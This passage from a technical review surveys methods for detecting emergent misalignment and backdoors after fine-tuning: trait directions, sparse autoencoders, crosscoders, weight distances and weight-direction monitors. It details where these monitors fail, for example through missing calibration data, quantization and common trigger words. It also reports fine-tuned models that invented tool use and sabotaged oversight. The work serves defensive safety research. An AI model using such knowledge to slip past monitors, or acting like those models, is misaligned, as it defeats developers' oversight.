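The test datasets that produced dangerous models partly resembled the calibration data. Training on the number sequences never made any of the four models dangerous, so all 24 dangerous runs came from risky financial advice or subtly wrong professional advice. The calibration data already included bad medical advice, and some of the professional advice was also medical. When the researchers left the medical dataset out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints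 for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

They then removed every advice dataset from calibration but added the extreme-sports data and the number sequences. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, and 68% when the extreme-sports data was left out. The increase probably came more from a shortage of dangerous examples than from the change of subject. The remaining calibration data had 65 dangerous checkpoints for Mistral, three for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma. The Mistral monitor missed only 1.9% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, while the other three monitors missed all of theirs.

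The failure on Qwen and Gemma was certain in advance because a random forest averages rates from its calibration data, so its prediction can't exceed the highest rate there. If no calibration checkpoint is above 6%, the alarm can never go off, however far the model drifts. Ridge regression doesn't have this limit, which may be why it missed only 34.5% of dangerous checkpoints on Qwen 14B, while the random forest missed all of them.

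A developer who wants such a monitor must therefore make misaligned versions of its own model, and should check that they are misaligned enough to be useful. Even then, the monitor only learns to predict the result of one behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning, hidden backdoors or models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

### Whether misalignment uses existing directions

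Taking directions from the reference checkpoint makes sense only if misalignment moves a model along directions it already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, it runs the same replies through the model twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the replies were identical, the differences in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences gave four directions for each of four subjects, and the sets overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random sets.

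Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. These results come from one model. Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may have removed the ability to give any kind of bad advice.

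Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of its misaligned answers. The rest may depend on other directions, which a monitor that tracked only the removed ones would miss.

Trait directions also seem to last through training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for four traits from 17 stages of the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training and could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest ones had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final pretraining versions, an angle of roughly 73°. A direction that far off may still change behaviour when used for steering, but using it to measure movement along the true direction would capture less than a third of that movement.

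It is less clear whether all misaligned models move in the same direction. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that the mechanisms in three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B had three attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention step) in common. Activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

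Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this similarity depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. A monitor that relied on one "misalignment direction" from advice data could therefore miss misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

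The two sets of findings may be compatible. Several directions can span a shared space, and two updates can move a model in perpendicular directions within it. If so, monitoring several traits would be better than monitoring a single direction, but no one has tested this explanation on the same models.

Li and colleagues also found that the reference checkpoint can help predict where misalignment will appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the average activation for the training prompts and the activation for each of 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This correlation is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer, so predictions for a single prompt would be worse. Models that were instead instructed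 to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the fine-tuned models had not switched wholesale to an evil persona.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores on individual questions from activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to ask the updated model first, without training any misaligned versions for calibration.

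## Comparing learned features before and after an update

Trait directions measure only the traits that a developer has thought to define. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands or millions of directions from a model's activations without labels. The developer can then check which of these directions respond differently after an update.

### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs that compute

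z = TopK(W(h − b) + c),

ĥ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ.

Here h is the activation, dⱼ is the direction for feature j, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. W, b and c are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features and a k of 100, so each activation is represented as a sum of at most 100 features. Because of this limit, each feature tends to respond to something specific, such as Python programming. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

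Suppose the activation for a phishing request contains 6 units of an "email" feature and 3 units of a "deception" feature. If an update cuts the deception feature to 0.5 and leaves the email feature unchanged, the feature values show which concept weakened, while CKA might hardly change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports this pattern in real models: activations before and after fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but their features diverged significantly. Some of that divergence may come from TopK, since a tiny change can move a feature into or out of the top 100.

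It is best to train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the reference checkpoint and use it for both versions of the model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) notes that SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Comparing two separately trained SAEs would therefore mix changes in the model with differences between the SAEs.

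### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues used a single SAE to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained it on the middle layer's activations for pretraining text, and it had 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers through the original model and the fine-tuned ones, and computed for each feature

Δⱼ = (average zⱼ after fine-tuning) − (average zⱼ before).

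They averaged these increases over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers, and kept 1,000 candidate features.

A feature's activation can rise without affecting behaviour, so the researchers next steered GPT-4o along each candidate's direction dⱼ, first using the same strength for every feature. For the most promising features, they then adjusted the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. They kept the ten features that most strongly made GPT-4o misaligned. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misaligned answers.

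The most powerful of the ten features activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In their main comparison, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But it doesn't account for every kind of bad behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

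The size of a feature's increase was a poor guide to its importance. The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest increase, and the other nine features on the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Although the study compared each misaligned model with a matched benign control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection with alignment, and many responded to, for example, prompt structure or particular tokens. A feature's rank didn't correlate with the effect of steering it.

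Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model by reading descriptions of them, and a fifth of these could induce misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In the other three models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for features picked at random from the same top 200.

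The method therefore depends heavily on steering, which requires a behavioural test that can already detect the problem. Wang and colleagues tried to loosen this requirement by ranking features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. A developer who read those 100 might have become suspicious, but would not have known which ones affected behaviour.

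### A feature that rises before the test score does

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In both series, the toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when 5% of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%.

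This experiment is some of the best evidence that an internal reading can reveal something a behavioural test misses. But each mixture produced a separate, finished model, so the experiment doesn't show that the reading can give early warning during a training run. The model with 5% bad data was not about to become misaligned. Its raised reading is a correct alarm for a developer looking for contaminated training data, but it may be a false positive for one who wants to know whether the model is dangerous. The researchers had also chosen the feature using models they knew to be misaligned.

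The 0% also depends on the test, which used 44 prompts and a strict grader that counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated by tampering with tests or hardcoding their results. The model scored 0% on the same misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature became more active. In three other behavioural tests, the model more often claimed to have used tools it lacked, sabotaged oversight and invented facts. The feature's rise therefore coincided with real problems, but a broader set of behavioural tests would have found them too.

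### Detecting 1% contamination

*CANARY* reports detecting harmful fine-tuning data when only 1% of the examples were harmful, while harm appeared in generated text only once the share reached 7.5%. The method takes the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations at the last token of a prompt, passes it through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model, and removes features that seem to reflect style. The score is the squared length of what remains, averaged over 10 to 30 prompts.

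The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice. The AUROC for separating contaminated from clean scores was 1.000 at every contamination level from 1% to 20%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score doesn't respond to just any change in the training data.

The comparison with generated text is much weaker. The text check used 30 prompts and counted contamination as detectable only if at least two answers (more than 5%) were harmful. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would produce fewer than two in about 55% of such checks. The choice of prompts probably mattered too. The check found nothing at 5% contamination, but elsewhere *CANARY* reports that a model with the same level of contamination had a harm rate of 70% before an intervention that suppressed 16 features cut the rate to 10%.

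A model's outputs also include next-token probabilities, which contain more information than the generated text. On a separate task, identifying individual prompts with harmful intent, *CANARY* had an AUROC of 0.96. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities had the same AUROC and requires no access to activations. The paper doesn't report KL divergence for the main task of identifying contaminated models, so it shows that the internal score beat a small text check, but not that it beat the best available measurement of outputs.

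The result was also less consistent outside the main experiment. Detection stayed at 0.95 or above for three of the four models but fell to about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose clean scores varied much more. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, reduced the AUROC on Qwen to between 0.82 and 0.86 when used with a rank of 4. All four models had only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters.

The gap between contaminated and clean scores grew only from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% contamination to 3.7 at 20%, although the paper's formula for the detection limit assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the contamination. The score may therefore partly reflect some other difference between the training runs. The paper infers its false positive rate of under 2.5% from setting the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, rather than measuring it on a large set of new benign models.

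### Whether an old dictionary can show something new

All these methods use an SAE trained on an earlier version of the model to read the updated one. This works if fine-tuning mostly reuses features the model already had. Galichin and colleagues tested the idea on six base models and their chat versions, a much larger update than most fine-tuning. The share of variance the old SAEs failed to explain rose by 7% to 8% between base models reading ordinary text and chat models reading conversations, but only 2% to 3% came from the change of model.

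The old SAEs worked even where the activations had changed a lot. The cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, typically only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Yet the SAEs' squared error on the chat activations was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still applies but its features become active in different contexts.

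Their main example is Gemma-2-2B's refusal of harmful requests, a habit the chat model learned in training and the base model lacks. For each version, they selected the 64 features that most distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and only five features were in both sets. They then combined the chat model's 64 features to approximate its refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Using the base model's 64 features instead worked much less well. An old dictionary can therefore reveal a new behaviour if that behaviour is built from old features.

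However, the approximation's cosine with the true refusal direction was only 0.51, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. An SAE's reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, can also contain information about an update. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* describes detectors meant to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. They did worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction, but recovered much of the lost signal from the error.

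A developer should therefore monitor the error along with the features. The total change splits exactly into two parts:

h′ − h = (ĥ′ − ĥ) + (e′ − e).

If the second part is large, the update has moved the activations in ways that the old dictionary can't express well. Transfer can also fail for a whole model. *saes usually transfer between base and chat models* found that SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, and that SAEs were generally bad at reconstructing the few activations with unusually large norms.

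Relying on a short list of known dangerous features is riskier than relying on the whole dictionary. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad advice with a penalty that stopped selected features from moving in the harmful direction. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, but misalignment returned with much longer training, apparently through other features or layers. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't push a model to avoid particular features in this way. But a developer who used the list during training could no longer treat low readings from the same features as independent evidence of safety.

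### Features after quantization

Quantization adds no new knowledge to a model, but it can make existing features less reliable. Duan ran the same text through the original Gemma-2-2B and copies with fewer bits per weight, using one fixed SAE to extract features from all of them. A feature counted as surviving if its activations in the original and the quantized copy had a correlation above 0.9 across tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

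| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved although nearly a fifth of the features fell below the cutoff. Most of these were degraded but not lost, and even at 6 bits no feature had a correlation below 0.5. Features that never became strongly active were the most likely to fall below the cutoff. At 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter for peak activation stayed above it, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

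These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. In a second model, Pythia-70M, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a cutoff of 0.9, but 80% did with 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. The original Gemma's perplexity was very high, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a check that gave the model more context. Small improvements in perplexity are therefore weak evidence of the quantized copy's quality. Duan used simple rounding and did not test whether the blurred features changed any behaviour.

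Frozen probes held up much better than SAE features under quantization. In Gemma-2-2B, standard 4-bit methods hardly affected the probes. Results also varied by quantization method. The probes probably held up better partly because each one adds up evidence from thousands of entries, so small errors tend to cancel out, whereas a weak feature can disappear in the noise. A safety argument that relies on particular SAE features therefore needs its own check after compression, even if the probes still work.

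### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, so it can include features that the reference checkpoint lacked. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works. The crosscoder reads both models' activations for the same text and computes one strength fⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

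ĥ = b + Σ fⱼdⱼ and ĥ′ = b′ + Σ fⱼdⱼ′.

If dⱼ has a length near zero and dⱼ′ doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in the updated model.

The original training method could make shared features look new. To keep few features active, it added a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖). Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the old model's activation and 10 to the new one's. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a reconstructed amount m that minimises

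(true amount − m)² + 6m,

where 6 is the strength of the penalty. The best m is 7 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The concept was present in both, but the crosscoder shows it only in the new model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The second artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. The penalty is the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or two separate ones with identical directions, so nothing in training favours the shared feature.

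Minder and colleagues developed a test for both problems. They find the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the old model's activations, and divide it by the best multiple for the new model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example the ratio is 0.2. Computing the ratio separately on the reconstruction and on the error shows which artefact is responsible.

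Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method found 3,176 features that seemed to appear only in the chat model, but most failed a test of whether they were really chat-only. Another method, BatchTopK, keeps only the most active features across a batch of text and doesn't directly penalise the length of their directions. Splitting a shared feature into two separate ones therefore uses up an extra place among the features kept. Most of the chat-only features found with BatchTopK passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several triggers for refusal.

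To check whether these features also affected outputs, the researchers added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. For the first nine tokens, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original method, the same ranking did not help identify which features reduced the divergence most.

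Even the improved crosscoder missed much of the divergence between the models. Using all its features removed 78% of the divergence on the first nine tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the reconstruction error removed slightly more than the features did. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. The chat-only features they found are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' account of feature reuse.

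The number of apparently new features also depends on how the crosscoder is trained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including one pair from two stages of training. Crosscoders with a TopK rule or a joint penalty found no features exclusive to either side. Results like those in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) therefore call for some caution. That paper used a three-model crosscoder and found many features specific to the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, but far fewer specific to the one trained with reinforcement learning. The difference may be real, since the same crosscoder was used for both models, but the absolute counts mean little.

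Small updates are a particular problem because the two models share nearly everything. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes from narrow fine-tuning. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) evaluates one alternative, which is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares a crosscoder with another alternative, an SAE trained directly on the differences h′ − h.

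### Reading the difference without a dictionary

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace strong enough to read without a dictionary. The agent described earlier, which identified the subject of fine-tuning in 91% of models, received activation differences translated into words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* produced these translations by inserting the average difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat tokens, then recording the model's most likely predictions. For a model that had learned to love cats from training on number sequences, the top ten predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although each had a probability below 1% and the top prediction was an arrow symbol. Steering with the difference also produced text about cats.

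The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model from before chat training, so a developer may be able to use this method without the immediately preceding checkpoint. The details of the training were harder to recover than its subject. The agent described the training largely correctly for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for an agent that could only question them.

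Another experiment supports the researchers' suspicion that the trace is a form of overfitting. In the fine-tuned model's activation, they swapped the component along the average difference for the original model's component. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text in all three models tested, but improved them on ordinary text in two. Mixing in one ordinary passage for every ten training examples greatly weakened the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the baseline, although the model also learned its false facts less well.

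Wang and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was probably one of the most prominent changes inside the model. They also knew which behaviour to look for. After a long post-training run with many goals, a dangerous feature would have to stand out among many harmless changes to be noticed.

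## Measuring distance between the weights

Unlike the earlier measurements, comparing weights doesn't require choosing prompts, so it covers every change, including those that no prompt would have exposed. But two updates that move the weights the same distance can have very different effects, with one leaving the model's behaviour intact and the other transforming it.

### Euclidean distance, spectral norm and the size of a LoRA update

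Let θ hold all the reference checkpoint's weights, θ′ the updated model's, and δ = θ′ − θ the change. The Euclidean distance is

‖δ‖ = √(Σ δⱼ²),

and the relative distance is ‖δ‖ / ‖θ‖. The same formula for a single weight matrix W, with ΔW = W′ − W, gives the per-layer distance ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, which shows where in the model the change happened. Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

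The Euclidean distance between two sets of weights doesn't show how the change is spread across them. If each of 8 billion weights moves by 0.00001, the distance is about 0.9, the same as if one weight had moved by 0.9 and the rest had not changed.

The spectral norm measures the largest effect that ΔW can have on a layer's output. Any matrix splits into a sum

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

where the uᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and so are the vᵢ. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The Frobenius norm is √(Σσᵢ²), and the spectral norm is the largest σᵢ. One singular value of 1 and a hundred singular values of 0.1 both give a Frobenius norm of 1. The spectral norm is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so no input of length 1 can shift the second layer's output by more than 0.1.

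LoRA already stores the update separately from the original weights. Nghiem and colleagues write the update as ΔW = (α/r)BA, where α is a scaling factor the developer sets, and its Frobenius norm is one of their weaker misalignment monitors. The individual norms of B and A are unreliable measures of the update's size, because doubling B and halving A changes both norms but leaves the update unchanged.

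Distance can also be larger for an update that does less damage to probes. If fine-tuning moves all 8 billion weights by 0.0001, the distance is about 9. Rounding the original weights to sixteen evenly spaced values between −0.06 and 0.06 moves a typical weight by about 0.0023, for a distance of about 207. Yet standard 4-bit quantization hardly affected Duan's probes, while fine-tuning often damaged them. Rounding errors are mostly unrelated to one another and tend to cancel out in a layer's output, whereas training changes many weights in ways that reinforce one another.

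### A change of 10 that does nothing

An update can move the weights a long way without changing any output. Suppose a layer computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ is always 0. Adding 10 to w₂ changes no output, because w₂ is only ever multiplied by 0. Adding 0.1 to w₁ changes every output by 0.1, up or down depending on the sign of x₁. Yet the first update is 100 times larger by Euclidean distance.

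The Fisher-weighted distance corrects this by counting each change according to its effect on the model's output probabilities. It follows from the KL divergence between the two models. For one prompt, let p(y) be the reference checkpoint's probability for the next token y, and p′(y) the updated model's:

KL = Σ p(y) [ln p(y) − ln p′(y)].

If δ is small, a second-order expansion gives

ln p′(y) ≈ ln p(y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

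where g holds the slopes of ln p(y) with respect to each weight and H holds the second derivatives. Substituting this into the KL divergence cancels ln p(y) and leaves the averages of g and H over all tokens, weighted by p(y). The average of g is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1, so any rise for one token comes with an equal fall elsewhere. For the same reason, the average of H equals minus the average of ggᵀ. That average of ggᵀ, taken over the reference prompts as well, is the Fisher information matrix F, and the result is

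KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

The Fisher-weighted distance is √(δᵀFδ). Euclidean distance is the special case in which F has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as if every weight mattered equally and independently.

Suppose the two-weight layer's output is the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. F is then the average of xxᵀ, which has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding 10 to w₂ gives a KL divergence of 0, and adding 0.1 to w₁ gives ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

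For a model with 8 billion weights, F would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical calculations often keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. This ignores interactions between weights. If both inputs to the layer were always 1, raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 would leave the output unchanged. The full matrix gives a KL divergence of 0 for that change, but the diagonal alone gives 1.

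The correction also makes the distance depend on the choice of prompts again. If the updated model receives an input of (1, 1), the change to w₂ that seemed harmless shifts the output by 10. Similarly, the weights behind a backdoor have little effect until a trigger appears. The Fisher-weighted distance could therefore be close to zero for a backdoored model tested on ordinary prompts, while the Euclidean distance would still include the change. A developer has reason to record both, although *RL's Razor* found that the weight distances it tested, including a Fisher-weighted one, predicted forgetting only weakly.

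The formula also shows that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that if one small training step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the Fisher-weighted distance is at most about √(2K) and the Euclidean distance at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ is a lower bound on how strongly the outputs respond to any direction the step could take. With K = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, the Euclidean distance could be as large as about 14. If the outputs don't respond at all in some direction, μ is 0 and the KL divergence puts no limit on the Euclidean distance.

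### Why the models must share a lineage

Weight distance is meaningful only between models that share a lineage, because independently trained networks can have the same units in a different order. The same limit applies to comparing activations entry by entry.

Take a network with two hidden units. The first has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has 0 and 5. Swapping the units gives a network that computes the same function, but the Euclidean distance between the original and swapped weights is √(9 + 9 + 16 + 16), or about 7.1. A layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! orderings, so independently trained networks will be far apart even if they have learned the same thing. Exporting a model with its units reordered would cause a false alarm for the same reason.

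Zhu and colleagues showed how much positions depend on this shared history. Reinforcement learning runs from the same checkpoint tend to change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found about 60% overlap between two runs with different random seeds, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues then rotated or reordered parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's function, and trained it again. The overlap with a normal run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

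Weight distances are meaningful between models that share a lineage, but they aren't comparable across model families. A relative distance of 0.01 may have very different consequences in a Llama model than in a Qwen model, so each family needs its own matched benign controls.

### Rank-one updates that change behaviour widely

A rank-one LoRA adapter is the smallest LoRA allows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it trains 8,192 numbers, about a millionth of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. It can change the layer's output along only one direction. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues showed that one such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training a single rank-one adapter on risky financial advice.

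The update has very few trained values and a very low rank, but it may still move the weights a long way. Rao and colleagues set α to 256, which with a rank of 1 multiplies BA by 256. An adapter's file size is therefore the wrong measure of its risk.

Raising an adapter's rank can even reduce broad misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and counted misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

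| Update to Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn only the narrow coding habit, so training instead strengthens a misaligned persona the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit separately. It also moved the average activation 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapter did, even though it changed the model's behaviour less.

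This pattern does not hold across all models and datasets. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When the researchers trained on bad medical advice instead, full fine-tuning of the 32B model produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time. The risk depended on the combination of data, method and model, none of which can be determined from the distance between the weights.

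Drake and Eberstadt also tested the effect of distance directly by repeating the full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty on ‖δ‖². As they strengthened the penalty, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to 0%, but the rate of misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. The size of the full update therefore doesn't explain why it caused so little misalignment. Because there was almost no misalignment to prevent, the experiment can't show whether a penalty would prevent it.

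### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Counting the changed weights is another way to measure an update's size, but researchers disagree about what the count means. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 68.5% to 96% of weights as unchanged after reinforcement learning, treating two 16-bit weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But near a value of 0.001, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are only about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can count as unchanged even though its stored value has moved.

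Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. Across a different set of published models, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the range for it is much wider.

The bigger dispute is whether training leaves those weights unchanged or makes small changes that rounding hides. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same reinforcement learning run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in four number formats. The figures are for a single transfer of weights from the trainer to the copies of the model that generate text.

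| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, FP16 | 2.43% |
| 16-bit, BF16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 reveals more changes than BF16 because it stores numbers in finer steps. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear. Ordinary fine-tuning can also look sparse. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites small language models in which 77% to 98% of the 16-bit weights never changed.

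Rounding doesn't fully explain why so many weights stay unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues identified the weights that had changed by the end of training, then repeated the training on only those weights. With two different algorithms, 94.0% and 90.5% of the new model's weights matched those from the first run, and the new model did slightly better on average on the test questions. Training the other weights apparently wasn't necessary. The researchers think most of the sparsity comes from training on familiar text. They report that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding isn't the only cause, since runs on different data changed similar regions of the model.

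The count of changed weights is a poor guide to behaviour under either explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of weights unchanged between DeepSeek-V3's base model and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even though R1-Zero had learned to solve problems through long written reasoning in more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer also cannot narrow the search to a few changed layers, because about 95% of weight matrices in Hu and colleagues' runs had at least one changed entry at each transfer.

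Zhu and colleagues also compared how much each kind of training changed the singular values of the weight matrices and rotated their main directions. In two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, reinforcement learning changed both much less than supervised fine-tuning did. These measures can also miss a large change. Replacing W with −W would reverse every output of the layer but leave the singular values and the space spanned by the main directions unchanged.

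### Monitoring along the directions that changed most

The singular vectors of ΔW show which directions an update changed most, and Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use them in *Watch the Weights* to monitor a model's inputs. In each layer, they take ΔW for the two matrices whose outputs go directly into the running activation and keep the 20 directions uᵢ with the largest singular values from each, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. Finding these directions requires no examples of the new behaviour.

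The monitor first processes ordinary conversations and records, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It then flags any input whose similarity falls outside one of these ranges, and widens the range to include it. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low for a given direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% with 1,280 directions would take about 256,000 inputs. The bound overestimates the rate because one unusual input often sets several records at once.

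Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. For eight of the nine combinations of training method and trigger, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the reply, with false positive rates below 1%. For the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged only 67%. The researchers suspect that the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were so common in the ordinary conversations that they widened the normal ranges. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

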